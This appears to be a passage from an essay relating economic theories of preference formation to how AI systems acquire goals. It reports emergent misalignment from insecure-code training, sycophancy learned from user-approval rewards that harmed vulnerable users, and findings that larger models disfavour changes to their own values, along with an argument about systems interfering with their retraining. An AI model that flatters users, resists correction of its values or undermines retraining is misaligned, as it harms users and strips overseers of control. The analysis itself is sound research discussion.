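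This meets Bowles's criterion of persistence, since the change appeared well outside the setting that produced it. The harmless result with the security class suggests that the code itself wasn't the cause. The model may have learned what kind of character would secretly give someone insecure code, and then completed other patterns as that character would. That explanation fits the DeepMind theory well. It also shows why absorbing values from human text has both benefits and risks, since the text includes good and bad characters.

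### What carries over from economics

Economists who take tastes as given usually accept that tastes have causes, and people who take an AI's goals as given usually accept the same about those goals. Bostrom suggests that designers might succeed in giving a system the goal they chose, or that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Bensinger quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who calls it a distortion to imagine that the AI that fills the world with paperclips comes from a paperclip factory. In Yudkowsky's version, the goal develops by accident from a reward signal used in training, and something shaped like a tiny paperclip happens to satisfy that goal best.

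To refute Bostrom or Yudkowsky, a critic therefore has to show both that training forms an AI's goals and that the way they form changes the conclusion, as it did when training made outcome A most agents' favourite. Dietrich and List make the same point about people when they distinguish fixed preferences from preferences that a theory leaves unexplained, though neither Bostrom nor nostalgebraist puts it this way. The DeepMind team objects mainly to unexplained goals, while nostalgebraist objects to fixed ones.

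Another lesson is that an AI's choices may not reveal its goals. The formula for expected utility keeps beliefs and utilities separate, but Baccelli's rescaled utilities showed that choices alone can't always distinguish them. He was writing about people, so applying his point to AI is an inference, though the mathematics doesn't require a human agent. An engineer can read a utility function they wrote, but someone studying a trained model has to infer its values, much like the economist watching Maya.

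The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used also mix tastes with beliefs. A model's preference for giving AI systems property rights might reflect a taste for the rights themselves or a belief that they would make people richer. AI researchers have an advantage over economists here because they can copy a model exactly. They could tell one copy that these rights would make people poorer and another that they would make people richer, then check whether the copies' preferences still match.

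Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Mazeika's team trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to estimate a model's utilities from this activity, and the probes worked better on larger models. This is evidence that the models represent something like the fitted utilities. But if those utilities combine a taste with a belief, a probe trained to predict them will estimate the combination rather than the taste alone.

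Heylighen comes close to saying that training on human writing gives AI models good values, but Mazeika and colleagues conclude from their results that undesirable values emerge by default unless someone controls them. They suggest that models' values become more alike as the models improve because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, the bad values they found may have the same source as the good ones Heylighen expects.

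Heylighen gives the example of developers rewarding models for answers that users like, which makes the models flatter people. He reports that some users have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy thinking. These systems had learned to please people, and in those cases that was harmful. Bowles makes a similar point about societies with his example of blood feuds.

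Further training may not always change what earlier training has formed. The evidence about people is discouraging, since East and West Germans' views of the state had almost stopped converging by 2017. The evidence about AI is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. But they also found that larger models rated changes to their own values less favourably. They stress that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

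Another contributor to the discussion of nostalgebraist's post explained why a model's objections might not matter at first. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A system with a fixed utility function would refuse a new one for a similar reason. But reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards, changes the system's values without needing its agreement. While people control the training, they can change those values or reverse the change. Bostrom's reason for guarding goals starts to matter once a system can foresee its retraining and interfere with it.

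Retraining is also different from the persuasion nostalgebraist hoped for. Engineers might easily change a model's goals by retraining it, even if no argument could. Another model might give in to any clever user and then return to its old values in the next conversation. Neither nostalgebraist nor Bostrom separates these cases, but a developer who wants to correct a system's goals needs to know which kind of change is possible.

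### AI systems that change what people want

Human preferences are also an input when developers train an AI to satisfy them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, complain that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, treats those preferences as a fixed target. They note that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They want developers to take responsibility for how their systems change people's preferences, and to ask whether people would endorse the changes on reflection and whether manipulation caused them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of their welfare. Suppose a man gets 6 units of satisfaction from an evening of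 documentaries and 4 from an evening of online quarrels, but a month of quarrels would raise the second figure to 9. A system that maximised his long-run satisfaction would show him quarrels until he preferred them, and his later choices would seem to make this the right decision. As with adaptive preferences, the new liking can't justify the process that produced it. The town council had a similar problem, but it could change its street only once for everybody, whereas a recommendation system can try a different approach on each user every day. Its developers could at least ask the man beforehand whether he wants to start enjoying quarrels.
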